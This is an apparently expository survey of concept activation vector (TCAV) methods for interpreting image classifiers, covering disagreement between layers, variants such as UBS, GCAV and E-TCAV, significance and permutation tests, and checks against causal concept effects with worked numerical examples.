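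These errors show that the vectors differ, but not how often the difference changes a conclusion. For that, Nicolson and colleagues count how many of a concept's TCAV scores lie above the average score of random CAVs, which is usually close to 0.5. If $K$ of $L$ layers are above it, the layer consistency score is

$$\left|\, \frac{2K}{L} - 1 \right|.$$

It is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

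Mean agreement on direction across layers was 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the last eight blocks tested in a ResNet-50, and 0.841 for the artificial shapes in Elements. Choosing a direction at random for each of eight layers would give 0.27 on average, so the agreement is much better than chance. However, 14% of the concept and class pairs in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or lower, as did 23% of those in Elements. The measure ignores the size of an effect and the ranking of concepts, and layers could disagree more often on these.

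### Error or information

If a concept's scores at two layers have opposite signs, at least one is wrong about how the concept in the image affects the output, even if each correctly measures how the network responds to its own layer's concept vector.

In Elements, "cross" scored as a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and as a negative influence at the next. The positive score is probably misleading. Each picture contained four shapes, and in the concept set for "cross" all four were crosses, so moving towards that set should leave less room for a red square and lower the logit. A poor probe is not an obvious explanation for the positive score, since test accuracy for shapes was above 93% at every layer used.

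In other cases, the difference in scores does reflect a difference between the layers. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures that aligned strongly with the CAV for "car" at successive layers of ResNet-50. The pictures for earlier layers contained boxy shapes unrecognisable as cars, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. A low score at an early layer may therefore mean that boxy shapes alone don't favour the class.

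A concept scoring highest at one layer is weak evidence that the network processes the concept there, because the quality of the vector, the scale of individual channels and the shape of the tail can all produce the same pattern. A more direct check is to take a step along the early vector, run the network up to the later layer and see whether the later probe detects more of the concept than before. If it doesn't, the two vectors probably represent different things.

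Concept scores can also agree across layers when the vectors behind them don't represent the intended concepts. In the melanoma classifier, many clinical concepts had similar TCAV scores across layers, and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect. But with the comparison images labelled "absent", concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar vectors. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the CAVs did not represent the intended concepts. An error in the concept set can affect every layer in the same way, so repeating the measurement at more layers won't reveal it.

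They advise creating CAVs at several layers. In their experiments on ImageNet and Elements, they concentrated on later layers where the probe's test accuracy was at least 90%. They left out the last convolutional layer because the part of the network after it is affine. When layers with accurate probes still disagree, they draw no conclusion. For "ruler" in the melanoma classifier, the results suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, although the accuracies of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point. Choosing the more plausible sign would have defeated the purpose of the audit.

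### UBS: correcting for the number of dimensions

Yeche, Harrison and Berthier proposed the Uniform Unit Ball Surface Sampling (UBS) metric to compare layers of different sizes (in Suzuki, Reyes and Syeda-Mahmood, 2019, *Interpretability of Machine Intelligence in Medical Image Computing*). They object to the earlier Br score partly because it divides by the largest score at each layer, which rules out comparisons between layers.

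1. For each test image $x$, calculate the gradient of the class's output with respect to the layer's activations.
2. Take the cosine $c_x$ of the angle between this gradient and the concept vector.
3. Average the absolute values of the cosines over the images.
4. Divide by the cosine that a random direction would rarely exceed in a layer with $n$ dimensions.
5. Attach the sign of the sum of the cosines.

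In one formula,

$$\text{UBS} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{x} c_x\Big)\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{|c_x|}{\sqrt{\log n / n}}.$$

Yeche and colleagues treat a concept as relevant if its UBS is above 1 or below −1. The divisor in UBS comes from a theorem about the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one. This cosine has mean 0 and variance $1/n$. According to the theorem, the cosine is below $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ with probability greater than $1 - 1/n$. This guarantee is too strong because the proof leaves out a factor of 2 in the exponent of a standard bound. The normal distribution gives a more realistic estimate.

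| | 2,048 dimensions | 100,352 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine needed for a UBS of 1 | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| Chance that a random direction exceeds it, by the theorem | below 0.05% | below 0.001% |
| The same chance, by the normal distribution | about 0.6% | about 0.07% |

The corrected chances are still small, so the error does little harm to the threshold. Reading UBS as the size of an effect is a larger problem. Suppose a concept covers the whole picture evenly and has a cosine of 0.05 with the gradient at the last block of ResNet-50. Global average pooling leaves this cosine unchanged but reduces the number of dimensions from 100,352 to 2,048. The UBS therefore drops from 4.7 to 0.8, and the concept goes from clearly relevant to irrelevant. This happens because UBS measures how surprising an alignment would be for a random direction, and the same cosine is more surprising in a larger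 layer even though the effect on the logit is the same.

UBS can also hide disagreement between images. If the cosine is 0.05 for half of the images and −0.04 for the other half, the effects almost cancel and the average is 0.005. UBS takes the average absolute value, 0.045, and gives it a positive sign, so the score is nine times the average.

Yeche and colleagues tested the score on two networks that distinguish calcifications from masses in mammograms. SqueezeNet was 93% accurate, and a smaller network with three convolutional layers was 87% accurate. The concepts were measurements of texture, such as contrast and entropy, and the researchers kept only those whose regression had an $R^2$ above 0.6. Unlike Br, this approach separates how well a network encodes a concept from how relevant the concept is to its output. High contrast and entropy shifted the prediction towards calcifications,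 and uniform texture shifted it towards masses, which agrees with earlier medical studies. The scores were fairly consistent across SqueezeNet's layers, but in the smaller network the most important concepts differed considerably between the last two convolutional layers. The researchers suggest that this might explain the smaller network's lower accuracy, but two networks are too few to tell.

UBS takes a cosine, which removes the effect of a layer's overall scale and the gradient's length. The divisor removes most of the general shrinkage in larger layers. Stretching a single channel can still reverse the sign of a result. In the earlier example with the gradient (2, −1) and the probe's normal (1, 1), it changes the cosine from 0.32 to −0.96. UBS also does not correct for vectors that represent different aspects of a concept at different layers.

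### GCAV: fusing the vectors

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept activation vectors (CAVs) instead of the score. It combines the CAVs from all layers into one global vector, then translates that vector back into each layer's space.

1. **Compression.** An autoencoder for each layer reduces its CAVs to a common length of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. An autoencoder is a pair of small networks, an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that reconstructs it.
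2. **Alignment.** A further network learns to place the compressed CAVs for one concept close together, whichever layer they come from, and to keep them away from CAVs fitted to random images. This is contrastive learning. A penalty discourages it from moving the vectors too far from where they started.
3. **Fusion.** An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight each input should get, mixes the aligned vectors and averages them. The decoders turn the result back into one vector per layer, and the usual TCAV procedure gives a score for each.

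The fusion stage minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\lambda_{\text{var}}\, \operatorname{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_L) + \lambda_{\text{cons}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}.$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_L$ are the TCAV scores at the $L$ layers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ is small if the new vectors resemble the aligned ones. The variance has three times the weight of the consistency term.

He and colleagues tested nine class-texture pairs in each of three networks. The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases, from an average of 0.124 to 0.044. The table gives the results for zebras in two of the networks.

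| Network | Concept | Mean score, before | Mean score, after | Standard deviation, before | Standard deviation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
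| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

The new scores look like an improvement in GoogLeNet. All three textures originally scored high for zebras in one middle layer, but the new scores separate stripes from the other two throughout the network. In MobileNetV2, zigzags score slightly higher than stripes for zebras in both the original and new scores, and the new scores only make this doubtful ranking look more precise.

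A fall in variance can't show that the scores are closer to the truth, because the method trains for it directly. In the toy network, the true grass vectors give correct TCAV scores of 0.5 at the earlier layer and 1 at the later one. Changing the earlier vector from (0, 1, 0) to (0.1, 1, 0) removes the variance, because the trace of stripes makes the sensitivity positive for both images and raises the earlier score to 1. The vector is now a less accurate representation of grass. The consistency term limits such changes, but a small one was enough here.

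He and colleagues offer two other kinds of evidence. Their concept heatmaps, made with Visual-TCAV, look more tightly focused on the zebra's body or the spider's web, but they show only selected pictures and report no measurement. They also altered the concept images for "dotted" so that one layer of GoogLeNet responded to them as if they were striped. At that layer, the TCAV score for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the fused vector rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the difference was smaller: the TCAV score rose by 62% and the fused score by 43%. This is reasonable evidence that fusion dilutes an error confined to one layer, but it comes from one concept and one class, and the attack was designed against ordinary CAVs. A more convincing test would use networks for which the correct answer is known, such as those trained on pictures with captions or stamped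 letters.

GCAV can reduce disagreement that comes from fitting a noisy vector separately at each layer. It does not remove errors that all the layers share, such as those caused by a biased concept set. It may also suppress real differences between layers, and readers cannot tell from the fused scores whether it has.

### E-TCAV: one layer as a stand-in

E-TCAV, by Aslam and colleagues, is a simpler method. If the layer of interest is among the last five, E-TCAV uses the layer just before the final weighted sum instead, usually the one after average pooling. The network is affine from that layer to the output, so scoring one CAV takes a single dot product and no test images.

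This shortcut makes sense only if the stand-in gives roughly the same scores as the layers it replaces. To measure this, fix a threshold between 0 and 1 and ask whether both layers' scores for a concept fall on the same side of it. They disagree only for thresholds that lie between the two scores. Averaged over all thresholds, agreement is therefore 1 minus the gap, and over a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$ it is

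$$\bar A(l, p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - |T_{c,l} - T_{c,p}|\big),$$

where $T_{c,l}$ is the TCAV score at layer $l$ and $T_{c,p}$ the score at the stand-in.

Aslam and colleagues calculated it for three image classifiers on four image collections (faces, skin lesions, artificial shapes and ImageNet). With SignalCAV, their preferred difference of means, agreement for the four layers before the stand-in was above 0.75 in 38 of 48 cases. The table lists the ResNet-50 results, starting with the layer closest to the output.

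| Layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Artificial shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet with an SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The ImageNet column covers the effect of stripes on classes such as zebra, tiger and leopard. At layer 3.4, the average gap from the stand-in is 0.76, so the results at the two layers are often nearly opposite. An SVM helps but doesn't solve the problem at the earliest layers. Nicolson and colleagues found a similar disagreement between layers in their ResNet-50, where stripes seemed to favour tigers and leopards at layer 4.1, but these classes seemed insensitive to stripes at earlier layers.

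In DenseNet-121, agreement on faces is only 0.200 at the layer nearest the output but 0.999 one layer earlier. This may be because each DenseNet layer adds only a few channels to a growing stack, so its own activations are a small part of what the output receives. Distance from the output evidently does not reliably predict agreement in every architecture.

A threshold of 0.75 is also less demanding than it sounds. Two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, for an average agreement of 0.67. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have an agreement of 0.8 but suggest opposite influences. The three toy concepts score 1, 0.5 and 0 at the earlier layer and, if the later layer keeps the watermark, 1, 1 and 0 there. Their agreement is then 0.83, but the stand-in's scores don't show that grass raises the logit for only one of the two images.

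E-TCAV uses one layer for all scores, which avoids disagreement between layers but doesn't explain it. The scores no longer vary with a layer's size or the shape of its tail, but they depend entirely on the vector at the stand-in layer and can't show differences between images. The method's clearest benefit is speed. In tests on faces, it took 13 to 32% less time than the standard procedure, which matters most to researchers who recalculate concept scores throughout training. For a single audit of a finished network, knowing whether the earlier layers agree is more useful than saving that time.

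## Telling a concept score from chance

Even a random set of images produces a concept vector, because two random sets never match exactly, and almost any vector produces a score. For example, if the first set happens to contain slightly more stripes and watermarks than the second, the toy network's vector might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The zebra logit then has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for both images, and the TCAV score is 1, the same as for real stripes.

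### Refitting against many random sets

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors with a significance test. They keep the concept set, draw a new batch of random images, refit the CAV and calculate the TCAV score again, typically 500 times. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores. If $\bar T$ is the mean of the $n$ scores and $s_T$ their standard deviation, the test statistic is

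$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{n}}.$$

A large $t$, positive or negative, means that the mean differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter between runs would explain. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which they set to 2.

In practice, people often use far fewer runs. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* gives an example with 10 random sets and a threshold of 0.05 without a correction, though the chapter recommends adding one. For the class "zebra", "striped" and "zigzagged" passed, but "dotted" did not. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of a control group instead of the fixed value of 0.5. It fits additional CAVs to pairs of random sets to get the control scores, then compares the two groups with a t-test.

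### What the t-test takes for granted

If both sets are random and equally large, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of $T$ into $1 - T$. Both orders are equally likely, so the average score is 0.5. This argument fails when sensitivities are exactly zero, as for the toy watermark, which scores 0 in both directions. A typical random vector may still score far from 0.5. With an affine tail, for example, half of them score 0 and the other half score 1.

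The larger problem is that every run uses the same concept set, so any accident in those images, such as a few extra stripes, affects them all. Even if the random sets are independent of each other, the scores are independent only if we treat the concept set as fixed.

The effect is easy to calculate for an affine tail and a difference-of-means CAV, because a run then scores 1 if the concept images have a higher average logit than the random images, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the "concept" is itself a random set, and 10 runs compare it with 10 other sets from the same source. It is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 11 sets, so the number of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. A valid test at the 0.05 level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time.

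| Runs | Runs scoring 1 that the t-test calls significant | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–1 or 9–10 | 36% |
| 30 | 0–9 or 21–30 | 65% |
| 500 | 0–228 or 272–500 | 91% |

More runs make the test worse, because they measure more precisely how this one set of concept images differs from random photographs, and any set differs a little. They add no evidence about the concept, which would require new concept images. Using random pairs as a control group doesn't solve this, because the runs with the real concept still all use the same concept images.

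The correction for two tests is also too small. Kim and colleagues tested three textures for "zebra" at about ten layers of GoogLeNet, which makes about 30 tests. Even if the tests were valid and independent, a threshold of 0.025 would give at least one false alarm in about 53% of such experiments.

### Shuffling the labels

Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. They randomly reassign the labels "concept" and "comparison" among the same images, fit a vector to the shuffled labels and calculate its class score. Repeating this 500 times shows what scores the procedure gives when the labels mean nothing. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one,

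$$p = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|S_n| \ge |S|\,\big],$$

where $S$ is the real class score and $N$ is the set of shuffled vectors. Each shuffle changes both sets, so the accidents of a single concept set no longer carry over from run to run. Pfau and colleagues report that the shuffled vectors are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much chance scores vary.

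One test for false positives used classes with no obvious link to the concept, "great white shark" for textures and "apron" for colours. Each was the first class in ImageNet's order that seemed unrelated. The test was run on several layers of GoogLeNet, and every significant result counted as a false positive.

| | Colour for apron, before correction | After | Texture for shark, before correction | After |
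|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CAV with permutation test | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| TCAV with t-test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test that calls everything significant gives no information. However, these percentages come from few tests. If there were three textures at five layers, as seems likely from the set-up, 13% is two false positives out of 15. The true influence is also unknown. Aprons may well come in typical colours, which would make some of the "false" positives real. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge this and considered using an untrained network, where the true influence is known, but concept vectors are often less accurate there.

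Robust CAV differs from TCAV in both its score and its test, so Pfau and colleagues also tried each score with each test. They included an intermediate test that compares a concept's score with the scores of uniformly random directions. The table gives the false positives for textures and sharks without correction.

| Test | Robust CAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 13% | 60% |
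| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing only the score lowers the rate from 100% to 93%, replacing only the t-test with the permutation test lowers it to 60%, and making both changes lowers it to 13%. The test therefore matters more than the score, but changing it alone was not enough here. Random directions are a weaker baseline than shuffled labels, probably because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector fitted to real images tends to follow the directions with the most variation.

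A test that rarely finds anything will also have a low false-positive rate. With an affine tail, the TCAV scores of real and shuffled vectors are all equally far from 0.5, so the p-value is 1 however strong the concept is. Robust CAV's class score has the same problem if there are only two classes. Pfau and colleagues' method still found significant layers when they repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments have no known answer, so they can't show how many real effects the method missed. A permutation test works better with the average sensitivity because it keeps the size of the effect.

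### Where the variation comes from

Different random images give different CAVs. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) used a CAV for "tail" to retrieve cat pictures with VGG16. Over 50 random seeds, the share of cats it found ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 20.9 percentage points. Slightly altering the images to separate the concept set from the random set more clearly, then averaging the vectors of ten classifiers, reduced the standard deviation to 6.4 points. The experiment measures retrieval, not influence on the output, and it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from each step.

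Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly such variation should shrink as the number of random images, $N$, grows and the concept images stay fixed. Under fairly mild conditions, the fitted vector converges and its variance falls in proportion to $1/N$. The sensitivity of an image is a dot product with this vector, so its variance falls at the same rate. Experiments with 10 to 300 random images confirmed this for several image networks and for text and tabular data.

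The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because it applies a hard threshold at zero. Suppose the noise in an image's sensitivity has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

| True sensitivity | Chance of a positive sign, $N = 100$ | $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 58% | 98% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If an image's true sensitivity is zero, its measured sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the noise in the concept vector becomes. All the images in a class share one vector, so many borderline images can change sign together and shift the class score substantially. Averaging the scores from $s$ separate runs reduces the variance of the score in proportion to $1/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with moderately sized random sets to get a stable score, and a difference of means computed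 with one large random set to get a stable vector.

Stability between runs can still make a score look more accurate than it is, because every run uses the same concept images. For a difference of means computed from 50 concept images and $N$ random images, the variance of each entry is proportional to $1/50 + 1/N$. Increasing $N$ from 50 to 5,000 makes the variance between runs a hundred times smaller, but reduces the total variance by only about half.

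### A smooth score instead of a sign

α-TCAV, the method of Schnoor and colleagues, replaces the hard threshold with the smooth curve $\Phi$. In its version for whole classes, it divides each image's sensitivity $S_i$ by the standard deviation $\tau_i$ that comes from uncertainty in the CAV:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right), \qquad \tau_i^2 = g_i^{\top}\Sigma\, g_i.$$

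Here $m$ is the number of images, $g_i$ is the logit's gradient for image $i$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the CAV. Changing the layer's units affects $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ equally, so this version does not depend on the layer's scale, as it would with a fixed $\alpha$.

The constant $\kappa$ controls how sharp the score is. A very large value gives the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs and no larger variance.

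In the toy watermark example, the fitted vector (0.01, 0, 1) contained a small trace of stripes that raised the TCAV score from 0 to 1. If the first entry has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the others are exact, the sensitivity is 0.02 for both images and $\tau$ is also 0.02. With $\kappa = 1$, the score is $\Phi(1) = 0.84$. For (−0.01, 0, 1) it is 0.16, so chance variation in sampling no longer moves the score all the way from 0 to 1.

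Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting one CAV to all the available images and estimating its covariance, rather than splitting the images over many runs. If an image's sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero with a CAV fitted to the full set, its sign is positive 98% of the time. Dividing the set among 25 CAVs makes the noise in each five times as large, so each sign is positive only 66% of the time, and the average over the runs stays fairly close to 0.66.

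This contradicts Wenkmann and Garreau's advice for scores, though both agree that a single hard-threshold score is unreliable. Averaging over runs is a reasonable way to rank concepts if every run uses the same number of images. But a score of 0.66 from small sets of images can't be compared with one from large sets. Estimating $\tau_i$ directly makes the uncertainty visible.

For a difference of means, one can calculate $\tau_i$ without the full covariance matrix. One projects the concept images and the comparison images onto $g_i$, divides the variance of each set's projections by its number of images, and adds the two results. Unlike runs with a fixed concept set, this calculation also includes the uncertainty from the concept images.

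Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on bird photographs with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the images per setting. The smoothed score that matched the average over five runs had the lowest variance of the four methods, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts and couldn't correct a biased concept direction. Some attributes were more common in certain species, and scores could differ considerably depending on whether the reference vector gave each species equal weight.

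### Less spread with a difference of means

The choice of estimator also affects the spread. Aslam and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs per concept and compared SignalCAV, which is equivalent to a difference of means here, with an SVM. The table shows the average standard deviation of the TCAV scores for SignalCAV, then for the SVM.

| Network | Faces | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Artificial shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
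| ResNet-50 | 0.000 / 0.042 | 0.111 / 0.268 | 0.047 / 0.134 | 0.123 / 0.120 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.003 / 0.149 | 0.229 / 0.314 | 0.079 / 0.127 | 0.070 / 0.132 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.000 / 0.082 | 0.123 / 0.251 | 0.040 / 0.120 | 0.106 / 0.095 |

SignalCAV had a smaller spread than the SVM in 10 of 12 cases, and the difference was small in the other two. Aslam and colleagues say the SVM's spread is larger because it depends on the images nearest the boundary, which change with every random set.

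The reported p-values are also lower for SignalCAV in most cases, but they come from the t-test against 0.5. If the runs share a concept set and the tail is affine, even a score of 1 in all 30 runs is weaker evidence than it looks. A random set would come first or last among 31 sets 6% of the time, so the result would just miss the usual 5% threshold.

### Correcting for many concepts and layers

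The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, however the tests depend on one another, but it becomes strict when there are dozens of concepts. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) does this with e-values, statistics that average at most 1 when a concept has no effect, so large values are evidence of an effect. Its false discovery rate guarantee also holds under any dependence between tests, which is useful because concept tests often share images and layers.

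Related concepts can also be tested in groups. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this with the units of a network that reads DNA. It arranges the units in a tree, tests the whole layer first and divides a group only if the group passes. A group with a tenth of the units has to meet a threshold ten times as strict. The paper lists TCAV among the methods without a statistical guarantee. This overlooks Kim and colleagues' t-test, but the false-positive results suggest that the criticism is fair in substance. The paper's test checks whether units carry information about the correct answer beyond the rest of the layer, so it doesn't replace a test of a concept's influence. Its statistical guarantee requires only valid p-values and a tree chosen in advance, so an auditor could apply the same procedure to concepts, testing "texture"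 as a group before testing stripes and dots separately.

### A worked procedure

Suppose an auditor wants to test four concepts at three layers of a skin classifier, for the melanoma logit only.

1. **Fix the list of tests.** There are 12, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. The count should include any concept or layer that the auditor later drops.
2. **Match the image sets.** Use, say, 60 images with the concept and 60 without it, from the same source. If the two sets come from different cameras, the test may detect the camera.
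3. **Calculate the effect.** Average the logit's gradient over the melanoma images to get $\bar g$, and calculate $\bar g \cdot a$ for each of the 120 activations. The difference between the two sets' averages is the mean sensitivity along the difference of means, with the vector at its natural length.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** Recalculate the difference for 5,000 random assignments of the labels. If $k$ of them are at least as large in absolute value as the real one, take $p = (k + 1)/5001$, which avoids a p-value of zero. The concept passes if $k$ is 19 or less. With 500 shuffles, it would pass only if $k$ were 0 or 1, so the result would depend heavily on luck.
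5. **Measure the stability separately.** Redraw both sets of images, with replacement, about 30 times and report the spread of the effect. This describes the uncertainty and doesn't produce another p-value.

The shuffling takes almost no computation because the 120 projections stay the same and only their labels change. An SVM would need a new fit for every shuffle. Opposite effects on different images can cancel in the average, so the auditor should also look at the individual sensitivities.

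A significant result means that the two sets differ in some way that affects the logit. Establishing that the named concept is the difference requires changing that concept in the images themselves. It is also useful to repeat the procedure with sets for unrelated concepts from the same source. If "ink" has no larger effect than most of these concepts, its small p-value is not very interesting.

The auditor should also report the layers that fail the significance test. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) computes the final TCAV score for "dog" by averaging over only the ResNet-50 layers that passed a t-test at 0.01. If five layers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 and only the first passes, this method gives 0.9, while the average over all five is 0.58.

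## Checking scores against changes made to the image

To measure the effect of stripes directly, one can add stripes to a photograph or remove them, leave everything else unchanged, and run the network on both versions. A concept score should predict how much the two outputs differ.

If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, the true change in the logit of class $k$ is

$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x')) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x)).$$

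This difference is the same for every layer $l$. A finite step replaces the real shift in activations, $f_l(x') - f_l(x)$, with a multiple of the concept vector. A derivative also replaces the tail with its slope at one point. A score can therefore be wrong because the vector has the wrong direction or length, or because the tail's slope changes away from that point.

### The causal effect of a concept

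Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the average of this change a formal definition. They describe an image $I$ as the result of concepts $C_0, \dots, C_k$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon).$$

Here $g$ is whatever process turns concepts into pixels, such as a camera in a street or a program that pastes objects into pictures. For a network with output $f$, the Causal Concept Effect of $C_0$ is

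$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big].$$

The symbol $do$ means setting the concept to this value and leaving the other concepts alone. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't, so the result would include the effect of everything else that tends to come with the concept. The definition assumes that the concept can be changed on its own, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other. The effect also depends on $g$, so pasting a car into a street scene may have a different effect from photographing the street with a car in it.

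Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, using pictures in which 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so repainting a bar did not change the answer. The CaCE of colour was therefore zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for "vertical" and one for "green", and the logit for "vertical" equals the first. In concept sets drawn from the biased pictures, 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red bars are vertical. The difference between the two sets' means is the vector (0.8, 1), and the logit's sensitivity along this vector is 0.8 for every image. If both sets had the same share of vertical bars, the vector would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would be zero.

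For an affine tail with weights $w$, the general rule is

$$w \cdot (\mu_c - \mu_r) = \text{average logit of the concept set} - \text{average logit of the comparison set}.$$

The sensitivity along a difference of means therefore equals the comparison without $do$. It equals the causal effect only if the other differences between the two sets have no net effect on the logit.

The next table shows four more networks, trained with different amounts of colour bias. The true effect comes from repainting the bars. The observed difference is the average output for red bars minus the average for green ones.

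| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first network ignores colour, and its observed difference of 0.21 is close to the 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 that correlation alone would produce. Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of colour. This conclusion is fair for the first network, where colour scores well above 0.5 despite being unused. For the other networks, the comparison is between different quantities, because a TCAV score is a share of images and not the size of an effect.

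The TCAV scores correctly rank the networks by how much they rely on colour, apart from one tie. They also give the right ranking in a second test, which used photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The true effects were 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, and the corresponding TCAV scores were 0.72, 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. Goyal and colleagues chose these two scenes because they are easy to confuse. With more distinct scenes, the networks tended to ignore the object, however often it appeared with one of the scenes.

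Repainting a bar is easy because a program drew it. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a class label, a concept label and a list of random numbers. Changing only the concept label gives a pair of images, and the average difference in the classifier's output over many pairs is an estimate of the CaCE. For the four networks in the table, the estimates were 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59, all close to the true values. A variant that starts from existing images was much less accurate. For the second network, it gave 0.04 when the true value was 0.39.

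Two proposed checks test the generator. Changing the class should have a large effect on the network's output, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none (it was 0.003 in a test with coloured digits). A generator can pass both checks and still be wrong. For example, if bicycles and cars usually appear together in its training photographs, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. In a test on hair colour in photographs of faces, the reference values came from another generator, so the scores could agree with them because both generators share a bias.

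### Captions, pasted objects and planted tags

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues uses a less direct reference, which is a network's accuracy on pictures without captions. This accuracy should be low if the network depends on captions. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that ranged from always correct for one network to always random for another. They then fitted one CAV to the objects and another to the captions, shuffling the other pixels in the caption images.

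For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks, and the object always had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, this accuracy rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the object's TCAV score. People who judged the same question from heatmaps did hardly better than chance, and whenever one of the two kinds of heatmap led them to the right answer, the other did not. But nobody judged from TCAV scores, so the experiment compares the scores themselves with people's interpretations of heatmaps.

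Accuracy without captions can also be misleading. Suppose the cab logit is $\min(1, o + c)$, where $o$ is 1 if the picture shows a cab and $c$ is 1 if it has the right caption. Either one is enough to bring the logit to 1, so the network would be just as accurate if only the captions or only the cabs were removed. High accuracy on pictures without captions shows that the object is enough for a correct answer, but the caption may still contribute when it is present. A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because a network trained only on captioned pictures may respond oddly to uncaptioned ones.

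*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* has a similar design with more networks. Ten networks learned to recognise scenes from photographs, some with a dog pasted in. The dog appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and, depending on the network, in those of zero to nine other scenes, so it was a better clue for some networks than for others. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when it appeared only in that class, but made almost no difference when it appeared in seven or more of the ten scenes. TCAV scores followed this drop across the networks more closely than any heatmap method did.

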